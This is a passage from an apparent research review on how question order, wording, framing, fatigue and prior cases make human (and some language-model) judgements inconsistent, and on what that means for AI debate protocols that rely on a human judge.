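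It is less clear why some experiments find primacy instead. One explanation is that an early suspicion of guilt makes people trust incriminating evidence more and exonerating evidence less. In *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, Engel, Glöckner and Timme point out that the search for a coherent account could produce either primacy or recency, since the first or the last piece of evidence may affect how people interpret all the rest. Recency may also occur because people recall the latest evidence most easily, but *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* cites earlier work in which recall didn't correlate with order effects when people judged step by step.

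Professional experience does not appear to protect people much from order effects. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of six real Polish cases to 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 laypeople. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and all four groups gave more weight to whichever half came last. The researchers found no evidence that the lawyers were less affected than the laypeople, although the groups were small enough that they could have missed modest differences. The participants read the cases at home, where nobody could check that they read the halves in order, but a laboratory follow-up produced the same effect. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts even found that order affected experienced tax advisers but not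 inexperienced ones.

Wojciechowski and colleagues also varied whether participants rated guilt halfway through. An interim rating made the final one more extreme, in the direction of the later evidence. Qiao and Lagnado's participants gave an interim judgement after the first side and showed no order effect, so an interim rating doesn't always have this result. Still, asking a debate judge for a provisional verdict after each round may change the final verdict.

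The belief-adjustment model predicts the strongest recency effect when pieces of evidence oppose each other, as the two sides' arguments do in a debate. A judge who reads the exchange turn by turn may therefore favour the last speaker regardless of the merits. Some of this effect may not show up in a yes-or-no verdict. Qiao and Lagnado cite a study in which order changed how likely participants thought guilt was but not how often they convicted.

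Language models can show the order effect too. Bessis and colleagues gave the six Polish cases to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2. Both rated guilt higher when the incriminating half came last, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating made the effect larger.

### The order of the questions

Answering one question can also change the answer to the next, even without new evidence. In a December 2008 poll described in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 78 per cent of Americans said they were dissatisfied with how things were going in the country. When the same question came straight after one about President George W. Bush's performance, 88 per cent said they were dissatisfied. The usual explanation is that the earlier question brings certain thoughts to mind, and people use them to answer the later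 one.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, found a regularity in such shifts. They examined 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, in which different people had answered the same two questions in opposite orders. In an invented example, pollsters ask 100 people whether politician A is honest and then whether politician B is, and ask another 100 people the same questions in reverse order.

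| Answers | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 45 | 52 |
| Yes to A only | 5 | 4 |
| Yes to B only | 15 | 16 |
| No to both | 35 | 28 |

Reversing the order raises A's rating from 50 to 56 per cent and B's from 60 to 68, but the number of people who give different answers to the two questions is 20 in both orders. This is the quantum question equality, or QQ equality, in which the combined probability of yes-no and no-yes is the same in both orders. The surveys strongly supported it. Inside Science reported that it held whenever the two questions were asked back to back, and failed in a survey that put a third question between them.

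Wang and Busemeyer (2013) had derived the equality in advance from quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics without any claim that the brain is a quantum computer. In this theory, a person may have no settled opinion before answering a question. Answering creates one, which can then affect how the person answers the next question. This resembles Wu's view that people construct preferences while they answer.

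*Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) instead attributes question-order effects to people's belief that the two answers are related, so that one answer is evidence about the other. That model doesn't require the QQ equality to hold, so the equality would need a separate explanation.

The quantum account has its own difficulty with repeated questions. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argued that people generally repeat an answer when asked again, even after a different question in between, and that conventional quantum models can't explain both this and order effects. Busemeyer, a co-author, later tested the point with Wang. In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (2017), they asked 325 people one question, then a related one, then the first again, for 12 sets of issues. The intervening question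 made the repeated answer less certain, as quantum theory predicts. A judge may therefore give a different answer within a single sitting because the verifier asked a related question in between.

The QQ equality describes groups, so it can't be used to correct an individual judge's answer. Where it holds, judges give conflicting answers to two related questions equally often in both orders, no matter how much the order changes the answers to each question. Researchers therefore can't detect order effects by comparing how often the answers conflict.

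Professional philosophers show these effects too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested this with trolley problems, which ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. Philosophers' judgements depended on which version they had read first, as much as other academics' did. The effect wasn't reduced by making participants wait and think about different versions of the scenario, by claimed expertise on the issue, or by having held a stable opinion beforehand.

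### The previous case

A judge's decision in one debate may affect their decision in the next, even when the two debates are unrelated. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision one way made the next decision slightly more likely to go the other way, after allowing for the merits of the cases. For asylum judges, the shift was at most a few percentage points. The effect was stronger after a run of decisions that went the same way, and among less experienced people.

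Chen and colleagues attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect chance to produce a more even mixture than it does. On this account, an asylum judge who has just approved two applicants feels that the next is probably weaker and reads the file accordingly. The main alternative explanation, which they couldn't completely rule out, is contrast, where an ordinary application looks poor after an excellent one. The gambler's fallacy depends on the previous decision, while contrast depends on the quality of the previous case.

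Contrast does seem to occur elsewhere. An article on PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes its author's study of Olympic synchronised diving, in which judges scored divers higher after a weak dive and lower after a strong one. But in *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking*, 60 people watched two unrelated trials, one criminal and one civil, and the order didn't predict either verdict, although a study this small could detect only a large effect.

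A case's position in a sequence can affect its rating, separately from any effect of the case just before it. *Save the last dance for me* reports that later performers received higher ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest and in figure skating. This happened both when judges scored each performance right after it and when they scored them all at the end, so forgetting the early performers can't fully explain the pattern.

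*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018) found a slower kind of carry-over. People looked at a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and said whether each one was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warnings and payment for consistency didn't prevent this. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical. People seem to judge each item against those they have seen recently, so a category widens as its clear examples become rarer.

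In visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans, rarity usually has the opposite effect and makes people miss more targets, as if the category had narrowed. In *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, Lyu and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to whether people were told after each answer if they had been right. With this feedback, people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without it, the category widened, as Levari and colleagues had found.

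Judges in real debates would mostly lack feedback, because there is no answer key. Training might also change the mix of arguments they see. If it succeeds in getting debaters to make fewer flawed arguments, clear flaws become rare, and judges may start calling arguments flawed that they would once have passed.

### Order in data annotation

The same effects appear when people label text for machine learning. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had annotators score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator described a contrast effect, suspecting that after several subjective texts in a row, they had started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next text too low.

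Four months after the first round, two of the annotators scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, while the two sets of new scores correlated with each other at 0.68. The researchers had chosen most of these texts because the original scores conflicted sharply, so the first round contained unusually many stray scores, and rescoring would probably have brought the annotators closer together anyway. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that the batch they shared influenced them more than their own standards did.

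In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label the same 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. Some people judged hate speech and offensive language on the same screen. Others judged them on two successive screens for each tweet, or went through up to 50 tweets for one label and then through all of them again for the other.

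| Layout | Hate speech (%) | Offensive language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8 | 51.6 |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5 | 54.4 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8 | 59.0 |

When the two questions alternated, order made little difference. It mattered more in the block layouts, where people found offensive language in 59.0 per cent of tweets if they looked for it first and in 54.4 per cent if second. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse work in the second block. An earlier experiment they cite used separate screens and found a larger effect. Annotators labelled 46.6 per cent of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3 per cent when it came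 second.

Labels for individual tweets also differed between layouts. Agreement between the two alternating layouts on the majority label for hate speech was only 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. Question order can't explain all of this disagreement, because different people labelled the tweets in each layout, and people disagree anyway. A second group using the same layout would have shown how much disagreement to expect without a change in order. The overall percentages are better evidence, since each is based on about 9,000 labels.

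Kern and colleagues also found that language models trained on labels collected in different layouts became different classifiers. Debaters learn to predict a judge's answers from this kind of data, so the order in which annotators were asked the questions may affect the debaters' predictions. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck and colleagues (2024) found that annotators' judgements of a tweet also changed with its position in the sequence.

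### The position of the options

A debate judge usually chooses between two answers, one of which must appear first on the page. Survey researchers have known for decades that the order of response options can change what people choose. They propose satisficing as the explanation, which Kern and colleagues describe as settling for a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. Someone who reads down a list and stops at the first acceptable answer will favour options near the top.

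If this explanation is right, position should matter most when both answers look acceptable or the judge is making little effort, and least when one answer is plainly wrong. Position would then make judgments of borderline cases even less consistent.

### What random ordering can repair

The standard remedy is to randomise the order, which can work perfectly for the stochastic oracle. Suppose a judge says yes to a question 90 per cent of the time when the supporting evidence comes last and 30 per cent of the time when it comes first. If a coin flip decides the order, the probability of a yes is 60 per cent. That probability depends only on the question, even though the judge's answer depends on the order, so the judge and the coin together behave like a stochastic oracle.

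The verifier has to toss the coin again for every answer. If it tosses once and then collects ten answers in the same order, it will get about nine yeses or about three, and rarely the six that the debaters should have predicted. All ten answers share the same error, and collecting more in that order would only make the wrong result look more certain. Giving every rater the same shuffled booklet causes the same problem.

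For the deterministic oracle, shuffling doesn't help, because choosing the order at random makes the answer less predictable. An honest debater who knew the order could predict this judge correctly 90 or 70 per cent of the time, depending on the order, but one who didn't know it would be right 60 per cent of the time.

The position of the options is the easiest thing to randomise, since nothing else in the debate depends on it. The order of evidence is harder. The debater who opens can be chosen at random, but a rebuttal has to come after the argument it answers. The order of questions is harder still to randomise when the verifier bases each one on the previous answer, because there is no fixed list to shuffle.

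Shuffling the cases turns the influence of the previous case into noise if the earlier cases come from a stable pool. One judge's successive answers may still affect each other, so the theory's independent draws would have to come from different judges or from well-separated sessions. Shuffling also can't undo the widening of a category that happens when a judge sees few clear flaws, because they are just as rare in any order. If the mixture of cases changes during training, the probabilities of the judge's answers change too, and debaters who learned the old probabilities will be wrong.

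Randomising the order of questions can give a stable average that still depends on the layout. In the earlier hate-speech experiment, annotators who saw the two questions on separate screens labelled 33.8 per cent of tweets offensive in one order and 35.4 per cent in the other. Randomising the order would have given a repeatable figure of about 35 per cent, but it would not have revealed that a different layout gives a different answer. Annotators who answered both questions on one screen labelled 40.0 per cent offensive.

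## Does the answer depend on how the question is worded?

Wording changes answers too, and randomising the order of two questions does not remove this effect. The debate proofs still hold, because two wordings count as two separate queries to a fixed oracle, and the debaters only have to follow a procedure that already specifies the exact wording of each query.

Suppose in one version of the caffeine review, the judge says whether each of 20 studies has a clear flaw, and the review drops every study that gets a yes. In another, the judge says whether each study is free of clear flaws, and the review drops every study that gets a no. If the judge answers no both times about three studies, those three stay in the first review and drop out of the second. An honest debater can defend either transcript with certainty, even if the two reviews reach opposite conclusions about caffeine.

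So the theory doesn't specify which answer counts as the human's judgement. The designers of a debate could fix one official wording, but the conclusion would then depend on who chose it. If they averaged over many wordings instead, they would have to decide which ones mean the same thing, and researchers still disagree about that even for the best-known experiment on the subject.

### The disease problem

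Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, had students imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, under which "200 people will be saved", and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose A. Another group chose between programme C, under which "400 people will die", and programme D, which had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although it has the same outcome as A.

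This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers when the wording changes but the content does not. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with their prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. If the value of a gain were its square root, wording the options as lives saved would make saving 200 people for certain worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 worth about 8.2, so people would play safe. Wording the same options as losses would make 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as about −16.3, so people would gamble.

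The effect has held up, at about half its original size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect of d = 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect varied between samples no more than chance would produce. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, describes a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries with almost the same result. He also describes a large experiment that varied what was at stake, the amounts, the probabilities and the order of the options. In that experiment, the gap between the two wordings averaged about 26 percentage points, compared with 50 in the 1981 original.

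Critics have questioned whether the two wordings mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200. A speaker's choice of words can also convey information, since people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. When one experimenter changed the certain option to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", the framing effect disappeared. That fits the critics' explanation, but it also fits prospect theory, because the new wording presents the outcome as both a gain and a loss. Kühberger notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of giving both numbers from the effect of giving both frames.

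Either view, if right, is a problem for debate. If the wordings mean the same thing, people are inconsistent. If they don't, people may be consistent, but the psychologists who designed the experiment changed the question without noticing, and someone writing queries for a debate could easily do the same. A judge also has less reason to read meaning into a speaker's choice of words when the speaker is a debater who chose them to win.

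Much of what researchers call framing doesn't test the fixed oracle. Kühberger separates equivalency framing, where the descriptions are meant to be equivalent, from emphasis framing, where they draw attention to different considerations. In emphasis framing, a politician might present aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a cost to the government. Someone who changes their mind between these descriptions may be responding to a new reason, as a judge in a debate should.

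### How large are framing effects?

Researchers have pooled hundreds of experiments, and the size of the effect depends a lot on what people are judging.

| What people judged | Pooled effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Risky choices, analysis from 1998 | 0.31 |
| Risky choices, analysis from 2018, corrected for publication bias | 0.52 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.50 |
| Moral scenarios, corrected for publication bias | 0.22 |
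| Attitudes to a food described by its good or bad side | 0.82 |
| Intentions towards the same kinds of food | 0.05 |
| Messages that stress the gains from acting or the losses from not acting | About 0.10 |

The moral figures come from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. The others come from Kühberger's review. He compares an effect of 0.60 to raising the share of people who give a particular answer from 36 to 64 per cent. By the same conversion, an effect of 0.22 would raise it from about 45 to 55 per cent.

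The two analyses disagree about publication bias. The 2018 analysis showed no sign that journals had favoured large effects. McDonald and colleagues found a suspicious cluster of results that were only just statistically significant, and their estimate fell by more than half once they allowed for small studies that presumably went unpublished. That correction probably goes too far, at least for the disease problem and its modified versions, which supplied 207 of their 243 effect sizes. Klein and colleagues reported every sample regardless of its result, and they put the effect for the disease problem at 0.60.

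The food studies come closest to what a debate judge does, because people in them rate something after reading one description of it. Beef can be described as 80 per cent lean or 20 per cent fat, and a debater could likewise say that 80 per cent of the participants in a caffeine study finished it or that one in five dropped out. The choice of description changed people's attitudes to food far more than their intentions. Kühberger also cites research in which the effect shrank or vanished once people could try the product. A judge who can look at the study directly may therefore depend less on the debaters' descriptions of it.

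### Do moral judgements survive rewording?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that he had never worked out how often a frame changes a judgement. She estimates this by comparing groups given different frames. If 88 per cent of people agree with a claim in one frame and 66 per cent in the other, she infers that the frame changes the answer for 22 per cent of people and that the other 78 per cent would answer the same way in both. Across the experiments she collected, about 80 per cent of judgements would have stayed the same, whereas Sinnott-Armstrong's example of unacceptable reliability was 55 per cent.

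Nearly all the experiments behind her figure, though, changed the order of the scenarios rather than their wording. The few that changed the wording replaced "you" with a named man as the person who has to act, and in those, 66 to 75 per cent of judgements would have been the same under either wording. Demaree-Cotton doubts that even these differences are framing effects, because readers know things about their own character and abilities that they don't know about a stranger.

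The method also gives the highest stability that the data allow. Suppose 60 of 100 people would say yes to one wording and 40 would say yes to the other. The totals would be the same whether 20 people switched from yes to no and the rest kept their answers, or all 100 switched, 60 from yes to no and 40 from no to yes. Most experiments show each person only one wording, so their results can't distinguish these cases. McDonald and colleagues similarly object that a difference between groups isn't the chance that a given person's judgement depends on the frame.

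In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people in different frames, using four types of framing effect. They concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. Such experiments need a baseline, because people also change their answers when the wording stays the same. Abercrombie and colleagues' annotators changed their answers to about a quarter of the items even though the wording was identical.

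Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, accepts for the sake of argument that most verdicts stay the same when the wording changes, but points out that wording can weaken a judgement without reversing it. In one experiment he cites, people rated how much control someone had over the outcome in a runaway-trolley case. The average rating was 4.28 out of 7 when that person was "you" and 5.12 when it was "John". A shift like this can change a conclusion that depends on weighing several judgements against each other. It would also matter in the stochastic debate protocol, since a judge who leans less strongly towards yes will presumably answer yes less often.

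Some moral judgements seem to resist framing. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing didn't affect people's views on which features of a case matter morally. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects were weaker when people held strong opinions or when what they were judging was extreme, such as a product in very bad condition. Repeated judgements are likewise least stable in borderline cases. An 80 per cent average is therefore not very reassuring if the other 20 per cent consists mostly of the steps an opponent would dispute.

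### Which paraphrases are harmless?

Researchers who study moral judgement often treat different words as interchangeable. *It's not right but it's permitted* points out that some ask people whether an act is appropriate, others ask whether it is right or permissible, and others ask whether they would do it themselves. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, compared four adjectives across 15 scenarios. People were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This needn't be a failing, since an act can be wrong without anyone having forbidden it, but it shows that paraphrasing a question can easily change its meaning.

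The way people give their answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Moral preference reversals* reports experiments in which 719 people judged two acts, directly killing one person to save many and indirectly killing one person to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they rated each act separately, but as better when they rated the two together. A debate judge who scores each side's argument separately might also pick a different winner from one who compares them side by side, although judging these dilemmas is very different from judging the quality of a caffeine study.

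No formal rule can determine which of these changes preserve the question's meaning. A debate's designers could treat a set of strings as one query and require the judge to give them all the same answer, but to choose the set they would have to make the kind of judgement about meaning that they wanted the oracle to supply.

### Agreeing with both sides, or with neither

A debate is about a claim and its denial, so it matters whether people who agree with one disagree with the other. Survey researchers have long worried about acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. They can detect it by giving opposite statements to two similar groups. If 60 per cent of one group agree that a study is well designed and 55 per cent of the other agree that it is badly designed, at least 15 per cent would presumably have agreed with both statements.

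When the verbs are "forbid" and "allow", people tend to say no to both versions instead. In a 1941 American survey that Klein and colleagues describe, 62 per cent of one group said no to allowing speeches against democracy, but only 46 per cent of another group said yes to forbidding them. If the two groups were alike, at least 16 per cent of people would have said no to allowing the speeches but would not have said yes to forbidding them.

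A common explanation, according to *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, is that "forbid" has extreme connotations. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the pattern to people who don't much care. They don't want to forbid the speeches or endorse them, so they say no whether they are asked about forbidding or allowing them. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* reports that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them differently into yes and no. On this account, both questions are equally valid measures of opinion. To study how people reach an answer, Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, modelled how long they took to answer such questions on medical and ethical issues.

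If people's attitudes are the same under both verbs, a judge may have one stable opinion of a study and still give conflicting answers. For example, the judge may think a middling study is neither bad enough to be called clearly flawed nor good enough to be called free of flaws. A debater whose claim is put to this judge loses, while the same debater wins with an acquiescent judge. In both cases the result depends on whether the procedure asks about the claim or its denial, and an honest debater cannot correct this even by predicting the judge perfectly.

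Giving each version of the question to half of the raters doesn't fully solve the problem. If 30 per cent of one half say that the study has a clear flaw, and 40 per cent of the other half say that it is free of clear flaws, the share who consider it flawed is 30 per cent on the first version and 60 per cent on the second. The average, 45 per cent, is repeatable, but it is a compromise between two thresholds for calling a study flawed and may not match the threshold that any rater uses.

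Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which wording affected answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual questions. Rewording should therefore change judges' answers less when the question is whether a production system runs a certain version of a library than when it is whether a flaw is clear.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Debate often works by breaking a large claim into smaller ones, on the assumption that the smaller ones are easier to judge. People's probabilities don't always survive the process. Tversky and Koehler offered an explanation in 1994 with support theory, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

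P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Now suppose that A means the same as "A₁ or A₂", where A₁ and A₂ can't both be true. The theory's central assumption is

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂).

People usually judge an event more likely when the question lists the ways it could happen, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. For example, people gave a higher total for the share of deaths due to natural causes when they estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately than when they made a single estimate for all natural causes.

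Here is how it could work in the caffeine debate, with invented numbers. The judge considers which flaw is the study's worst, so that the parts don't overlap.

| Question | Support for yes | Support for no | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the study have a clear flaw? | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Does it have one, the worst being that many participants dropped out? | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Does it have one, the worst being that the researchers knew who had taken caffeine? | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
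| Does it have one, the worst being something else? | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |

The last three possibilities together make up exactly the first, so their probabilities should add up to 0.40, but they add up to 0.70. If a single question listed all three, support for a flaw would be 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 against 6 for no flaw, a probability of about 0.54. The list alone would move the judge from thinking the study is probably sound to thinking it is probably flawed.

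This causes trouble for an argument made of sub-claims, because the definition of a fixed oracle doesn't require its answers to fit together. In the prime-counting debate, Alice couldn't give a false total without also giving a false count for one of the halves, because the two counts have to add up to the total. In the caffeine example, an honest debater who predicts the judge's answers correctly will report 0.40 for the whole and 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for the parts. The opponent can point out that the parts add up to 0.70, even though each figure is an accurate prediction. If the debater changes the figures so that they add up, at least one becomes a wrong prediction, which the opponent can challenge.

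The same effect can make a good plan look bad. A plan with ten steps fails if any step fails, so a debater can list ten ways it could fail. The list will tend to make failure seem more likely than if the debater only said that the plan might not work. Support theory predicts that the two wordings will get different answers, but not which answer will be closer to the truth. If the judge had forgotten about dropouts, for example, a list that mentions them could make the judge's answer more accurate.

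Unpacking doesn't always raise the judged probability. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming unusual examples could lower it, presumably because people then thought about the weak cases instead of the typical ones. The original version of support theory also implies that the judged probabilities of a claim and its direct alternative always add to one. Acquiescence and the forbid/allow pattern suggest that this won't hold for every pair of opposing questions in a debate.

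### Do expertise, careful thought or incentives help?

Careful thought seems to reduce framing effects somewhat. Kühberger cites experiments in which they grew under time pressure and shrank when people had to deliberate. But he finds no consistent link between framing effects and people's usual thinking style, and people who are good with numbers are only slightly less susceptible. Giving judges more time may therefore help more than selecting reflective ones.

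There is less reason to rely on expertise. McDonald and colleagues found no reliable difference between students and other participants, but neither group consists of experts. Demaree-Cotton's collection includes a dilemma in which someone can shoot one prisoner to save the rest. Changing whether that person was "you" or "Jim" shifted the share of laypeople who thought there was a duty to shoot by 34 percentage points, and the share of philosophers by 27 points in the opposite direction. If the change of person is irrelevant, the philosophers were about as inconsistent as the laypeople, and debaters trained on laypeople's answers would have predicted a shift in the wrong direction for philosophers. In 1995, Redelmeier and colleagues found the unpacking effect in physicians' judgements about patients.

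People who see both wordings don't necessarily correct themselves. McDonald and colleagues found a clear framing effect (d = 0.67) in experiments where each participant answered in both frames, although this figure isn't directly comparable with the one from experiments that gave each frame to a separate group. In the disease experiment where the effect disappeared, both descriptions were in the same sentence, so participants didn't have to remember the other version or recognise it as equivalent.

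The effect of incentives is harder to predict. A reward for consistency can't help someone who sees only one wording, because they have no conflicting answer to notice. Paying Levari and colleagues' participants to be consistent didn't help, but their standards were changing gradually, which may be harder to notice than a conflict between two sentences on the same page.

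## Does a judge's answer change with fatigue, time of day or practice?

Judges change, even when the question, its wording and everything they saw before it stay the same. Their attention may fade over a session, so they miss things they would have caught when fresh. They may drift towards whichever answer takes the least effort. They may also learn with practice and come to apply a different standard.

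In the caffeine review, a judge whose attention is fading misses the dropouts because they appear only in a footnote. A judge who increasingly favours the easy answer sees them but passes the study, because calling it flawed would mean explaining why. A judge who has learned to regard dropouts as a serious flaw now rejects studies they would have passed last month. A night's sleep should restore the first judge's attention and the second's willingness to make an effort, but it won't return the third to their old standard.

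Most field studies record only how often people gave each answer at each time of day, which is weak evidence of why their answers changed. In the best-known example, researchers have argued for years about whether the judges changed at all.

### The parole judges

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session they ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time. By the end the rate was close to zero, and after a break it returned to about 65 per cent.

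Danziger and colleagues proposed that making decisions is tiring, and that tired judges default to leaving prisoners where they are. Favourable rulings did seem to take more work. They lasted 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. But the researchers had no measure of the judges' fatigue and couldn't separate the effect of eating from that of resting.

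The fall to nearly zero also depends on the last few positions, which only the longer sessions reached. When Danziger and colleagues looked at 80 per cent of each session's cases instead of 95 per cent, the drop shrank from 65 percentage points to about 45. Almost half of the "refusals" were only postponements.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected in 2011 that the cases didn't come in random order. Attorneys, a parole judge, and prison and court staff told them that the board tried to finish one prison's cases before taking a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. In their data, these prisoners succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. The approval rate would therefore fall during a session even if the judges never tired. On those figures, though, it would fall by only 20 percentage points even if every prisoner at the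 start had a lawyer and none at the end did. Danziger and colleagues replied that the trend remained when they accounted for legal representation, but they didn't report whether it was as large as before.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, raised a statistical objection. He simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake, and so would give each prisoner the same answer at any hour, but who avoids starting a long case just before a break. Because favourable rulings take longer, this judge tends to postpone the cases that will end in parole. With five minutes left, 46 per cent of the unfavourable cases would still fit into the session, but only 12 per cent of the favourable ones. In the simulation, 36 prisoners in 100 deserve parole, so about 4 of their cases and 29 of the others would fit, and only about one in eight of the cases heard at that point would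 end in parole. The postponed cases then open the next session and raise its approval rate.

This explanation requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner assumed the judges had no such foresight, he still got a drop of about 15 points, partly because the original analysis had left out the last 5 per cent of each session's cases, which were more often long and favourable. He estimated that these mechanisms could produce a drop of 15 to 45 points. They don't easily explain why the first prisoners of the day did so well, since judges would rarely carry a case over to another day.

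The size of the effect has also made people suspicious. Glöckner converts it to d = 1.96, more than three times the framing effect that Klein and colleagues found for the disease problem. In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, a psychologist argues that no psychological mechanism could produce an effect so large, and that his colleagues should stop teaching and citing the finding. Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022) objects to the finding's frequent use as an argument for bringing AI into the courts.

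Two of the original researchers returned to the same setting with new data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). Across 804 rulings, the parole rate fell from roughly 60 per cent to 30 per cent over a session, a decline about half as large as in the original study. After allowing for the features of each case, the chance of parole fell by 1.4 percentage points with each further case.

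Prisoners with lawyers tended to appear earlier, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had said, but the decline remained when the researchers weighted the data to make lawyers equally common early and late. Glöckner's explanation implies that cases should be longer at the start of a session, but they weren't. The decline shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers left out the first three cases or the last three.

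These checks make it likely that something about the judges does change, but by much less than the 2011 figures suggest. The new rulings aren't an independent replication, because they come from the same parole system and some of the same researchers studied them.

A falling approval rate doesn't show whether the late rulings were too harsh or the early ones too lenient. Meier and colleagues could partly answer this because they knew who later returned to prison. By that measure, the late rulings were worse. Prisoners whose cases came later in the order were more likely to return, by about one percentage point per position, and the researchers attribute this to the judges' refusals.

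### Other courts, clinics and laboratories

Evidence from other courts points to smaller effects. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examined 96,318 hearings in a large American city, at which 41 judges decided whether to release people until their next court date. Release rates fell substantially over the first few hours of a shift, but mostly because the mix of cases changed. After adjusting for this, release rates fell by about 6 percentage points in the hours before lunch and again before dinner. They did not rebound after either meal, nor did they decline in the sessions that followed. If tiredness had caused the earlier falls, a break of an hour or more should have reversed them.

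Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, found a larger change in an Arkansas traffic court, where court staff said that cases came up in random order. In preliminary hearings, which typically last about a minute, judges dismissed around 30 per cent of charges at the start of a session and under 18 per cent at the end. Trials, which last an hour or two, showed no such pattern. They accounted for only about one charge in nine, so the study could have missed a modest decline, but the contrast makes sense if fatigue matters most for quick decisions. In that case, fatigue would affect a debate judge who rules on dozens of isolated steps in a sitting more than one who reads a long exchange before each verdict.

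The direction of the time-of-day effect varies. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which judges were less likely to grant asylum to applicants they heard earlier in the day.

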